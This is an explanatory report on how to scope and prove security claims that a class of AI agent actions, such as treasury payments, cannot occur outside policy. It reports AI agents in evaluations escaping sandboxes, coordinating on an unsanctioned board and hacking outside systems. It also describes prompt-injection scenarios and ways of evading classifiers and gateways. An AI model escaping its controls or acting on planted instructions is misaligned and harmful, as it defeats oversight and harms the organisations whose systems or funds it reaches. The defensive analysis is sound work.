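# Proving that a class of AI agent actions is protected: scoped security claims and the evidence they need

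## What a security claim about an agent has to establish

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a payment service, a mail server or a command line. Companies use agents to pay invoices, send email, edit databases and deploy code. The people who sell or operate these systems usually make security claims about them, such as that someone approves every payment, that external email is under control, or that the agent runs in isolation. Any of these claims can be false even if every component of the system works as its maker describes.

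A security claim about an agent concerns an effect, which is a change outside the agent that matters, such as money leaving an account, regardless of which tool caused it. An operator may control payments well but have almost no control over email, so the claim needs to name an action class, a set of actions defined by their effect. An action class is *protected*, in the strict sense, when its effect cannot occur unless the action satisfies a stated policy. That guarantee depends on a threat model, which describes who might try to cause the effect improperly and what access they already have.

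A hypothetical company holds some of its cash in USDC, a digital token that its issuer redeems one to one for US dollars. The company's treasury agent reads supplier invoices and may transfer up to 10,000 USDC from the account treasury-01 to recipients on an approved list. The finance director tells an auditor that the agent's payments are protected, but whether that is true depends on much more than the agent.

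### From a model's output to an effect

A language model produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its parameters. In this example, the call names the transfer tool and gives an amount, a source account and a recipient's address. A program called the harness reads the message and runs the tool, which sends a request to the payment service. The effect occurs only when the service moves the money. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, warns that a harness does not provide isolation just by being present; isolation depends on the machine the harness runs on and the controls around it.

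The operation an agent executes may differ materially from what the user asked for. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) traces how a user's request becomes a goal, then a plan, then one or more tool calls, and finally a concrete operation with every parameter fixed. For example, "Pay the hosting bill" contains no address and perhaps no amount, so the model has to get both from elsewhere.

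The payment service has little information about this history. It checks for a credential, which is a key, password or token that it accepts as proof that the sender may use the account. Whoever holds the credential can generally cause the effect, with or without the agent. The credential also doesn't show what the agent's task was. "A runtime credential is not task authority," OpenAI writes in its guide, which gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised the agent to sign.

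In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an invoice, a web page or a tool's response. The model receives the planted instructions in the same stream of text as its operator's, and it may act on them. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can therefore try to influence a payment by the treasury agent, so a threat model that covers only dishonest employees would be too narrow.

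An attempt to steer a payment does not always lead to a payment. In another of OpenAI's cases, text in a code repository instructs a coding agent to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. The agent may try to comply, but the change won't reach production if the repository's rules block it. A security claim about effects can therefore be true even if the agent is easy to fool.

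### Four uses of the word "protected"

When the finance director calls the payments protected, she may mean that they carry a label, such as a line in a policy file that marks transfers as high-risk or a padlock beside the transfer tool on the administration screen. A label records that somebody thought the action needed care. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) deliberately uses the word this way. It defines "protected execution" as the occurrence of a state change that the threat model singles out as consequential, and states that the word implies neither authorisation nor adequate security. Under this definition, both a theft from treasury-01 and a proper payment are protected execution.

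She may instead mean that a component decides whether each proposed transfer complies with the policy and returns "deny" when the recipient is not on the list. Security engineers call this component a policy decision point. Its answer has no effect until another component acts on it. If the harness logs the denial but runs the tool anyway, the money is still sent. An authorised transfer can also fail at a later stage. Wu and colleagues distinguish between the stages at which a request is proposed, authorised, commanded, attempted and carried out.

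A stronger meaning is that a check can refuse the transfer. An enforcement point is a component that can refuse an action before it takes effect, for example a gateway that alone holds the payment credential and sends nothing without a "permit". OpenAI distinguishes these enforced controls from advisory ones, such as a second model that reviews the action and recommends passing it to a person. Advisory checks can catch ambiguous cases that a fixed rule misses, but according to OpenAI's guide, they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

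Even if a gateway refuses every improper request it receives, the agent may be able to move the money another way. It may have a browser tool and a logged-in session on the payment service's website, or be able to read a file that contains a second key to the account. Each of these is an effect-equivalent path, another route that produces the same effect, and finding them all is a separate task. The transfers are protected in the strict sense only if the gateway refuses correctly and no such path bypasses it.

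The weaker meanings are used so often because they are easy to demonstrate. A vendor can show a visitor the padlock, the "deny" response or the gateway's log of refusals. The absence of another route depends on the rest of the system, so no single screen can show it.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's conclusions. The panel worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run his own programs. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position because it has an account, working tools, and often a command line.

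The panel's answer was the reference monitor, the idea that a system validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised references. One can draw the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and in each cell the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that implements the idea:

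- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

The study requires that the check always be invoked. If some programs must be exempt, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves resist tampering and be small enough to verify. In the treasury company, a nightly job that pays fees directly from treasury-01 would fall under this rule, however harmless its purpose. Size is limited because there is no basis for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the mechanism works in all cases.

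Anderson showed how a real machine failed, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs had to go through the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with this check suspended. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

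By the middle of the decade, security researchers called the requirement of constant invocation "complete mediation", the principle that a system checks every access to every object for authority. For an agent, it means that every path to the effect passes through the enforcement point. This is harder to arrange than it was on the Air Force's machines, where all programs ran on one computer and a mechanism beneath them could in principle intercept each reference. The money in treasury-01 sits in another company's system, which accepts requests from anyone with a valid credential. No component of the agent's harness handles all those requests by default, so the operator has to force them through the enforcement point by taking credentials away and closing interfaces.

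Wu and colleagues define the property exactly. They call a complete set of conditions that suffices to bring about an effect a "causal realization witness". Let W(a) be the set of all feasible witnesses for action a. A boundary B is non-bypassable for a when W(a) is not empty and every witness in W(a) passes through B. If W(a) could be empty, any gateway would count as non-bypassable for payments from a frozen account, because no such payment is possible.

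Passing through the boundary is necessary but not sufficient. The same paper distinguishes bypass, where the effect occurs by a route that avoids the boundary, from improper mediation, where the route runs through a boundary that someone has compromised, disabled or misconfigured. An employee who can add names to the approved list without a second signature can send money to anyone through a gateway that works as designed. Tamper resistance therefore has to cover the policy and its inputs as well as the gateway's code.

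Mediation also gets harder as the agent can do more. Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the computers of 1972, provided that users had only the query facilities and could not use them for general programming. A treasury agent with one transfer tool resembles such a user. An agent that also has a shell and open network access can do general programming, and OpenAI warns that combining the two can bypass higher-level controls.

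Finally, a reference monitor enforces a policy but does not assess whether the policy is wise. Suppose a fraudulent supplier is on the approved list and sends an invoice for 9,000 USDC. The gateway permits the transfer because it satisfies the policy, and the company loses the money even though its claim of protection remains true.

### Conformance claims and deployment claims

A conformance claim is that an implementation meets a written specification, whereas a deployment claim is that an action class is protected in a particular running system. Vendors can support a conformance claim without examining the customer's system, but buyers tend to interpret it as a deployment claim.

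EBL-Core, a specification by Wu and colleagues, defines when one fully specified action may receive a grant, a checkable permission to carry out that action, and what a component must verify before anyone uses the grant. Wu and colleagues tested a small reference implementation for financial transfers. All 34 fixed test cases and 15 further checks came out as specified, and in each of 100 trials where 32 simultaneous requests tried to use the same grant, exactly one succeeded. These results concern conformance to the specification. EBL-Core states explicitly that it does not establish complete mediation, the truth of the evidence it receives or correct outcomes in the outside world, all of which depend on the deployment. Wu and colleagues work for a security vendor and tested their own artifact, so the results call for some caution. The disclaimers are easier to accept because they go against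 the company's commercial interest.

Suppose the treasury company installs a gateway that fully conforms to this specification. Two years earlier, someone in finance wrote a script for month-end transfers, and its key to treasury-01 is still in a configuration file on the server where the agent runs commands. An invoice arrives with planted text that leads the agent to run the script, which sends 50,000 USDC to a stranger. The conformance claim is still true, because the gateway never received the request and so could not refuse or log it. But the deployment claim is false, and has been since the company put the agent on that server.

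A gateway can also protect transfers without conforming to a published specification. A home-made gateway may hold the only credential to the account and refuse the requests it should, even though no certificate records that the transfers are protected. Conformance is still useful because an assessor, the person who checks a claim made by someone else, can largely take a conforming gateway's handling of requests as given and spend the time on its configuration and on ways to bypass it.

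Anderson made the same distinction in 1972. The panel wanted proof that the abstract model of a secure system was sound, and then a separate certification of each system built to the model, including verification that the system did not circumvent the model's mechanisms. Later product certification schemes developed this division much further.

### Isolation in the laboratories' own tests

In July 2026 two leading AI developers discovered that some of their supposedly isolated systems had not been isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which controls were supposed to keep agents off the internet and, in most settings, apart from one another. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.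 Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on a shared, unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes.

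OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in six of 141,006 evaluation runs had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left it open.

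These were tests of hacking ability with the usual safeguards reduced, so the frequency of the failures is a poor guide to how often a payment agent would go wrong. The way each claim failed is still relevant. OpenAI had controls, but the agents got round them. Anthropic's statement about internet access had no working check behind it. The absence of alarms was also weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong, since the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Reading 3,000 of the runs, chosen at random, would most likely have turned up none of the six.

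A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators who test its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close human supervision and with no internet connection.

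## Name the action class and write the claim

The finance director's statement that payments are protected doesn't define a payment. Defining it as a call to the transfer tool is quickest, since the harness already lists its tools by name, but a claim based on that definition covers too little because other tools can move the money. It also groups together calls with quite different results.

### Define the class by its effect

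Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, a design for passing security information intact from one control to the next, offer a definition that does without tool names. Two actions a and a′ are effect-equivalent when they change the outside world in the same way:

a ≡ₑ a′ if and only if Effects(a) = Effects(a′)

Their example is a data leak. An agent may be able to send the same data out by email, by a web request, through a browser, from a shell or through a remote agent. A company that claims to control disclosure because it checks the email tool has checked only one of these five routes.

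Tool names also hide differences between actions. In another of Zheng and Yang's examples, a policy gateway approves an operation called payment.transfer, which sends 5,000 to the alias of a known merchant. A later component, which replaces the alias with a bank account, inserts the attacker's account. A list of permitted tools lets the request through because the operation is still called payment.transfer, even though the money now goes to the attacker.

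The definition, read literally, is too strict to serve as a class. Two transfers of different amounts have different effects, and even the same transfer may leave different log entries depending on whether it went through the gateway or the website. Whoever writes the claim must choose which features of the outcome matter and group all outcomes that share them. For the treasury, let E be the set of all changes in which USDC leaves treasury-01. An action belongs to the class if its effects include a member of E, whichever tool, person or script started it.

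Writing E down reveals cases that a list of tools would miss. USDC, like many digital tokens, lets an account holder grant someone else an allowance to withdraw funds later. Granting the allowance moves no money, so it falls outside E, but the later withdrawal falls inside E, and the company can prevent it only by controlling allowances. Someone who sorted actions by tool might well have treated granting the allowance as a change to account settings.

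### Published ways of dividing actions

Runtime controls need classes too, because a control has to know what kind of action it is dealing with before it can apply the right rule. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, treats agent actions much as an insurer treats risks. A runtime charges each action a reserve, and if the remaining budget cannot cover it, the runtime substitutes a safer step or asks a person. To compare databases with refunds and airline bookings, Chen sorts every action into one of seven authority classes, using properties of the action and a fixed order of rules:

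1. An action that binds an outside party is an external commitment.
2. Any other action that moves money is monetary-high or monetary-low, depending on whether it exceeds a declared cap.
3. Any remaining action is destructive if it irreversibly overwrites or removes data, a modifying write if someone can reverse the change, an additive write if it only adds data, and read-only if it changes nothing.

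The order determines which class a payment falls into. Chen classes a vendor wire transfer with simultaneous notification as an external commitment, and a customer refund as monetary-high or monetary-low. An auditor who asked for all payments would have to look in three classes.

Chen checks the scheme with a renaming test. A tool called archive_account, run in a mode that permanently deletes the account, gets the same class as an openly named deletion, the same reserve of 1,000 units and the same treatment when the budget is too small. Two other tests exposed gaps. One sent a command to delete a table through a tool that passes raw commands to a database. A naive classifier labeled this a generic external commitment, so the runtime reserved 230 units instead of 1,000 and ran the command within a budget of 500. The other test split a $500 refund, which the runtime would have stopped, into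 ten $50 coupons, each small enough to need no reserve. The revised rules unpack the database command before classifying it and add up the money that goes to one customer over a rolling period. Chen constructed only a handful of cases, so they show that the revised rules handle known tricks but provide little evidence about new ones.

The coupon case applies to the treasury too. A limit of 10,000 USDC per transfer permits five transfers of 10,000 to the same recipient within a minute. To bound its losses, the company also needs a policy limit on the total amount transferred.

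Taneja and Weber (2026) divide actions much more finely in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. Their product, OATS, examines each command an agent is about to run and assigns it to one of 33 consequence classes, which distinguish, for example, writing documentation from changing a software dependency or reading a credential. When a command fits several classes, OATS chooses the most severe, so adding a harmless command to a dangerous one does not lower the assigned severity. An agent can earn the right to act unattended in 20 of the classes after enough clean approvals, but never in the other 13.

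This lets an operator relax the rules for documentation while keeping them strict for credentials, but evidence about one class does not carry over to another. Taneja and Weber calculate that it takes 59 clean approvals in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and OATS counts separately for each class on each resource. The 33 classes reflect the software work that OATS supervises, and none of them is a payment. OATS would probably classify the treasury company's month-end script as generic shell execution, along with any other unremarkable command.

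*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sorts actions by how a control should decide about them. The control always blocks forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database. For the context-dependent categories, it also looks at the session and may deny an action that the policy normally allows, allow one that it normally denies, or defer the decision when it has too little information. For example, an agent may normally be free to email outsiders, but not right after reading customers' personal data.

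These categories are useful for writing a policy, but they can't be used to name the class in a claim, because the same email moves from one category to another as the session changes. Errico's sample rules also show how easily a rule meant to match an effect can end up matching only a name. One blocks external messages after access to personal data, but only if the tool is called "email", so it would miss the same data sent by a web request. Another searches for the words DROP DATABASE and would miss a series of commands that deletes the tables one by one. The rules are only illustrations, and AARM allows operators to write better ones.

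A claim does not require a taxonomy of everything an agent can do. "Transfers out of account treasury-01" is narrower than any of these published classes, and an assessor can check it largely against one account's records. It does not cover email or a second account, which would need separate claims. Broad classes are more useful earlier, when an operator is deciding which actions need a claim.

### Classification errors and the default

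Any control that treats classes of action differently depends on sorting actions correctly. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) requires fresh evidence before a consequential action, such as a current measurement showing that a backup database is up to date before an agent promotes it to primary. An action is consequential if the worst loss that the system's model predicts reaches a threshold in the policy, and actions below the threshold may follow a lighter process. He and Yu explicitly limit their guarantee to correctly classified actions.

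That limit is reasonable for a paper about a mechanism, but not for the treasury company. "Transfers that we classify correctly are protected" is a much weaker claim than the finance director's. The company has to show that its controls recognise every transfer, or ensure that any unrecognised transfer fails.

He and Yu also warn that read-only actions are not automatically low-risk, because reading can disclose information or put a load on a live system. Chen charges no reserve for reads, tracks them in a separate budget and leaves pricing privacy to future work. In the treasury company, an agent would obtain the month-end script's key by reading a configuration file, which looks harmless under most schemes.

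Some actions fit no class. An early version of OATS had no rule for them, so a shell command that matched none of its patterns was left unclassified and passed the gate. OATS now assigns such commands to generic shell execution by default. This only partly fixes the problem, because generic shell execution is one of the classes in which an agent can earn unattended use. In Taneja and Weber's trial with a live agent, it also accounted for 145 of the 170 commands that the gate held or blocked, so an operator tired of prompts would be tempted to relax the gate for that class first.

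Other designs have stricter defaults. When the system cannot model what an action would do, He and Yu require a conservative classification or escalation. When Chen's runtime cannot tell which action an agent's proposal refers to, it considers up to five plausible readings and records the reserve for the most expensive one. For payments, the simplest default is for the gateway to reject any type of request the policy does not name. But if the payment service introduces a new kind of batch transfer, legitimate payments that use it will fail until someone updates the policy.

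A default does not help when the classifier mistakes an action for something milder, and only tests can show how often that happens. Taneja and Weber took commands whose class was not in dispute and rewrote them without changing their effect. OATS gave a sufficiently severe class to all 35 commands that they had wrapped inside another command or chained to harmless ones. It failed on all three sequences that downloaded a script, marked it as executable and then ran it, because no single step both fetches and executes remote code.

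The overall success rate was 52 per cent if each of the eight rewriting techniques counts equally, and 75 per cent if each of the 59 rewritten commands does. An attacker who knew the results would use the technique that worked every time, so evidence about a classifier should give results for each technique. It should also name the version tested, because some of OATS's classifications changed between releases. Taneja and Weber sell the product they tested, though they deserve credit for publishing a benchmark that it passes only about half the time. Outsiders can rerun the tests but can't read the classification rules, which are proprietary.

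A low rate of false alarms would not prove that a class of actions is protected either. Taneja and Weber manually checked 100 sets of agent instructions that OATS had flagged and judged 92 of the flags correct. They do not know what share of the forbidden instructions OATS missed, which matters more for a claim of protection.

An action is easier to classify close to the point where it takes effect. A program that reads shell commands has to infer what a script will do when it runs. A gateway that holds the only key to treasury-01 receives requests about that account alone, with the amount and recipient in fixed fields, so it has much less to infer.

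### What the claim must specify

Naming the class does not yet make the claim checkable. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the required records, which an assessor can obtain from named writers;
- the decision rule, which determines what findings would support or contradict the claim, or leave it undecided.

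Zhao and colleagues adapted the list from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting the work. The claimant has to fix all four elements before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise the company could shrink the scope after seeing the records, or an assessor could demand evidence that nobody had agreed to keep. The claim "Our agent is safe" can be rejected without checking any logs because it doesn't meet the definition.

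The policy version matters even in a simple case. Wu and colleagues illustrate EBL-Core with a treasury account subject to two policies. The root policy, which no other policy may weaken, allows transfers of up to 10,000 USDC. The operational policy allows only 9,000 and requires approval from a quorum. A transfer of 9,500 satisfies the root policy but violates the operational one, so "it complied with the policy" could be true or false depending on which policy the speaker meant.

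The claim names the writers of the records because an assessor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. For example, the agent's own log is weak evidence that the agent behaved properly.

Zhao and colleagues' decision rule mostly concerns what happened during a period, but a claim of protection also concerns what could have happened. Every transfer in November might comply with the policy only because nobody planted an instruction to run the month-end script. The claim therefore also needs a threat model and lists of assumptions and exclusions.

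Zheng and Yang provide a good model for all three. Their attacker controls the web pages, emails, documents and tool responses that reach the agent, can make the language model propose any action, and can take over an intermediate component and sign messages with its key. The attacker cannot forge signatures under other keys, alter the code that makes the final check or compromise every mandatory route to the effect. Zheng and Yang present these limits as assumptions that their protocol does not prove. They also exclude several questions, including whether the user asked for the right thing, whether a trusted source told the truth and whether someone could make the service unavailable.

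Wu and colleagues set out what else must hold before conformance to EBL-Core supports a conclusion about real effects:

- The action must be impossible without the grant.
- Checking the grant, using it up and causing the effect must happen as one indivisible step.
- The component that executes the action must do exactly what the grant describes.
- The operator must close other routes to the effect or govern them separately.

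A deployment claim should state how the system meets each condition. For evidence, Wu and colleagues point to an architecture review, the authority configuration, key management, the integration of the executing component and a bypass analysis.

The hardest of these conditions is that only the gateway holds a credential for treasury-01. If the company lists this as an assumption, it assumes most of what it set out to show. It can more reasonably assume that the payment service rejects requests without a valid credential, because the company cannot inspect that service and everyone who uses it relies on the same behavior.

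Exclusions can similarly leave a claim true but uninformative. "Every transfer made through the gateway satisfies the policy" would remain true even if the month-end script bypassed the gateway and drained the account. A claim may exclude some effects or attackers, but it should not exclude an inconvenient route to the effect it covers.

### The treasury claim, written out

The table turns "all payments are protected" into a full claim. The limits, dates and version numbers are hypothetical, like the company.

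| Element | Change to the original words | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Action class | Replaces "payments" | No USDC can leave account treasury-01, whichever tool, person or program starts the transfer, |
| Period | Replaces "all" | at any time from 1 to 30 November 2026, |
| Policy and version | Gives "protected" a standard | unless the transfer satisfies treasury policy version 3: at most 10,000 USDC per transfer and 30,000 in any 24 hours, to a recipient on the approved list at the time. Two people must sign each change to the list. |
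| Threat model | Says whom "protected" is against | This holds even if an outsider controls everything the agent reads, the agent attempts anything its tools and files allow, and one finance employee misuses ordinary access. |
| Default and classifier | Adds a rule for unfamiliar requests | The gateway refuses any type of request that the policy does not name. The company supplies results, by technique, from tests of gateway release 4.2 with renamed, split and batched requests. |
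| Assumptions | Adds conditions | The payment service accepts only valid credentials and reports every transfer. Nobody has compromised the gateway's machine. |
| Exclusions | Adds limits | The claim does not cover other accounts, misconduct by the payment service's staff, two employees acting together, or whether a listed supplier's invoice is genuine. |
| Records and writers | Adds evidence | The payment service writes the account statement. The gateway writes the decision log, which the security team keeps. The policy system writes the signed history of the policy and the approved list. The security team writes the inventory of credentials and routes. |
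| Decision rule | Adds a way to lose | The claim is contradicted if a transfer breaks the policy, or if an attacker within the threat model had a usable route around the gateway. It is supported if every transfer on the statement complies and matches a permit in the log, and a search covering the whole period finds no such route. Otherwise it is undecided. |

The company can check the wording before it tests the system. The action should still fall within the class if someone renames the transfer tool, splits a payment into ten parts or moves the money from a browser. It does here because the class is defined by money leaving an account and doesn't mention a tool.

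Under the decision rule, an open route makes the claim false even if nobody has used it. If the month-end script's key is still in its configuration file on 1 November, the claim is false. The nightly job that pays fees directly from treasury-01 also makes the claim false, so the company has to send the fees through the gateway or pay them from another account.

The new claim is narrower than the director's statement in most respects, since it covers one account for one month. Zhao and colleagues similarly narrowed a loose claim about approved emails when they rewrote it. The treasury claim is broader in one respect, because it includes transfers that employees start by hand, which the director may not have had in mind when she spoke of the agent's payments.

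The full version also lets a reader work out how much the company could lose while the claim remains true. The policy permits 30,000 USDC in any 24 hours, or 900,000 over the month, all of it to recipients on the approved list. If that is more than the company can afford to lose to fraudulent suppliers, it needs a stricter policy.

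## Find every path to the effect

Any usable route around the gateway contradicts the treasury claim, so the company has to search for such routes and show an assessor how it searched.

### Work backward from the money

A search that starts from the agent's list of tools finds only the routes that somebody registered as tools. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, start from the other end. They take each lasting effect, identify the system that makes it final, and walk back to every entry point through which someone could request it. For treasury-01 that system is the payment service. The company should therefore ask first what the service accepts as an instruction to move money, such as an API request, a transfer on its website, a withdrawal under an allowance or an uploaded batch file. It then asks who or what can supply each of these. Along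 the way it lists:

- the tools the agent can call, and the interfaces behind them;
- subprocesses, meaning the programs that those tools can start;
- credentials, including copies in files, backups and browser sessions;
- the people who administer any of these systems;
- powers to update, recover, override or switch off a component.

People tend to forget update, recovery and credential replacement because no ordinary payment uses them. Wu and colleagues include them in the same inventory as the everyday steps.

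Each route then gets one of three marks. A route is mediated if it passes through the gateway while the gateway and its inputs are intact. It is denied if something blocks it, such as a revoked key, and someone has confirmed the block by trying the route. Every other route is open, including any that nobody has tried yet.

If a route stays open, the company has to narrow the claim. It should change the effect or the period the claim covers, because excluding the route by name would make the claim uninformative. For example, if the company can't alter the nightly fee job until 10 November, the claim can start on 11 November. If the payment service caps the job's key at 200 USDC a day, the company can claim that no more than 200 USDC a day leaves the account outside the policy.

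These marks depend on the deployment meeting two obligations. Event-mapping completeness means that every real effect in the class appears to the check as an event of that class. Mediation coverage means that every such event reaches the check before the effect occurs. Suppose the gateway forwards a batch file of 40 transfers to the payment service as an ordinary document. Coverage holds because the file went through the gateway, but the mapping is incomplete because the gateway did not identify the transfers in it. With the month-end script, coverage fails because the gateway never receives the transfer, although it would recognise it.

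Zhu and Wang also assume separately that the inventory matches the deployed system and that the standard description of each request matches what the final system does with it. They tested part of the second assumption with 720 damaged requests, each of which lacked a required field or named the wrong command or kind of action. Their reference implementation rejected all 720 before any effect. However, the requests arrived in a structured format, so the result provides little evidence about free-form shell commands.

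### The closure condition and its stress tests

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, state exactly what a finished search has to show. They built SpecHarness, a runtime system that checks whether an agent has followed its written instructions before accepting its work as complete. Most of the paper concerns instruction-following rather than attackers, but it includes a condition that an action must meet before SpecHarness may claim to prevent it:

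Closed(a, H) = 1 if and only if, for every π in AvailPaths(H), π ∼ a ⇒ GovernedByAuth(π, a) or Denied(π)

Here a is the action, H is the environment in which the agent runs, and π is a path available there. π ∼ a means that the path can produce an effect equivalent to the action's. An action is closed when every available path to its effect either goes through the authorisation procedure for that action or is blocked.

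Li and colleagues then tried to break the candidate surfaces, meaning the sets of tools and interfaces for which they hoped to make the claim.

| Kind of test | Cases | Correct | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate path | 176 | 174 | 2 |
| Fallback path | 176 | 174 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 261 | 3 |
| Subprocess | 132 | 128 | 4 |
| Direct access, malformed proposals, token scope and stale tokens (220 cases each) | 880 | 880 | 0 |
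| Total | 1,628 | 1,617 | 11 |

SpecHarness handled every direct-access attempt, malformed request and bad token correctly. All 11 violations came from the 748 cases that tried less direct routes to the effect, and subprocesses had the highest violation rate, at 3 per cent.

For alternate paths, 174 of 176 cases were correct, a success rate of 98.9 per cent. The two failures refute a claim of "no bypass", although the same rate would be excellent for a spam filter. The rate is also a poor measure of the company's risk, because it depends on which cases the testers chose, and an attacker who discovers one of the two paths can use it every time.

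Li and colleagues drew the same conclusion. They withdrew the no-bypass claim from every surface with an unresolved violation, rather than advertise an overall success rate of 99.3 per cent. Of the 250 mandatory requirements in their main benchmark, 110 qualified for preventive checks. For the other 140, SpecHarness lets the action happen in an isolated environment and validates the result afterwards. That works for a file the agent has written, but not for a payment, because the USDC has already gone.

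They also report that no unresolved bypass remained on the surfaces that kept the claim. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because removing every surface that fails a set of tests leaves only surfaces that passed them. Passing new tests written after the exclusions would be stronger evidence. A company that repairs a bypass instead of excluding the surface also needs new tests. Four subprocess failures may share a cause, and patching only those four could leave a fifth.

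### Who can make the effect happen

A route through the gateway can still be unsafe if the wrong person controls the gateway. Wu and colleagues' method, authority decomposition, therefore involves identifying which parties can bring about the effect, alone or together.

It starts from the realisation witnesses introduced earlier, each of which is a complete set of conditions that suffices for the effect. The analyst assigns every power in a witness to a trust domain, which is everything that one party, or one compromise, controls together. Let Req(w) be the set of domains that witness w needs. A coalition of domains is sufficient if it contains Req(w) for at least one feasible witness, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The minimal sufficient coalitions for action a are then:

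M(a) = min⊆ { Req(w) : w ∈ W(a) }

The symbol min⊆ means that the analyst discards any set that contains another set in the collection.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a device that produces digital signatures. Normally, one domain sends the command, and a second runs the check and signs. A third domain, responsible for maintenance, can install firmware that signs without the check. The minimal coalitions are therefore {command, check} and {maintenance}. Because the maintenance domain can produce a signature alone, someone who looked only at the normal workflow would wrongly conclude that a signature takes two domains.

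Counting components or people gives wrong answers for the same reason. In another of their examples, a payment needs approval from two of three approvers, but all three share a system for recovering lost credentials, so whoever runs that system can supply both approvals. In a third, an AI agent's transfer passes through four components, including a policy service and a boundary that can refuse it. If one party administers and updates all four, that party alone can make the transfer. If a separate party controls the boundary and the component that posts the transfer, the agent's side can't make the transfer alone.

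Requiring W(a) to be non-empty prevents a gateway from passing when its inventory is blank. Tests need a similar safeguard. If the test network blocks the payment service altogether, every attempted bypass will fail, but so would a legitimate payment. The company should first show that an ordinary payment through the gateway succeeds in the same setup.

Wu and colleagues apply the method to a signing product from their employer, Havenlon. In the ordinary route, a Linux computer sends a command with two signatures, one from the user and one from an online service. A component called the Arbiter checks both signatures, and a secure component then signs the requested message. This route involves five trust domains: the computer, the user, the online service, the Arbiter and the secure component.

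The Arbiter recognises the user and the online service by certificates stored in numbered slots. Wu and colleagues found in the source code that the Linux computer could send a message that overwrites these certificates, and they found no separate approval step. The computer can install two certificates whose private keys it holds and supply both signatures itself. That route needs only three domains, since it doesn't involve the user or the online service. It still goes through the Arbiter, so it isn't a bypass in the structural sense.

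Even "three domains" may overstate the protection. Wu and colleagues count the Arbiter because it has to be running, but they also note that it evaluates requests mechanically once it has the right inputs. An attacker who controls the Linux computer doesn't need to corrupt the Arbiter. For this reason they ask four separate questions about any upstream party:

- Can it change the check's rule?
- Can it supply everything the check needs to accept a request?
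- Can it disable the check while the effect remains possible?
- Does any route avoid the check?

Certificate replacement gives the Linux computer the power to do the first two.

The preprint is not peer reviewed, and its authors work for the vendor whose product they analysed. They assumed that the five domains are independently controlled. They took the routes from source code and product documents rather than from a deployed device, which may have others.

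### Agents that switch interfaces

Some agents can click through a website, type commands, call an API, run a script and use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Zhu and Wang describe an agent with permission to give someone read access to a particular code repository. Granting access through the dialog box triggers a check, but an equivalent command reaches the same stored permissions through a handler that nobody registered, so the agent can avoid the check by typing the command.

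Their remedy is to draw the system as a graph, with an arrow from each component to the next that handles a request. For every registered route r, and every path π from its entry point to the system that makes the effect final, they require:

V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅

Each path π to the effect must contain at least one enforcement point, so V(π), the set of components on the path, must overlap with Cut, the set of enforcement points. A program can verify this by deleting the enforcement points from the graph and checking whether any entry point can still reach the effect. Zhu and Wang's example has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They damaged the inventory in 24 ways, for instance by removing a route or adding an edge that bypasses the check, and the verifier rejected all 24.

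A second experiment compares weaker designs on 1,732 scenarios. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right answer in 576 of them, and a single policy shared by all five interfaces did so in 1,440. The shared policy missed 96 cases in which the agent obtained approval on one interface and used it on another, 96 in which the target changed between approval and execution, and 100 in which permitted steps added up to a forbidden disclosure. The full design got every scenario right, but Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the rules that define a right answer. The comparison shows which failures each safeguard addresses, but it doesn't measure resistance to a new attack. Outsiders can't rerun it because Zhu and Wang, who work at a company called Accentrust, have kept the code and traces private.

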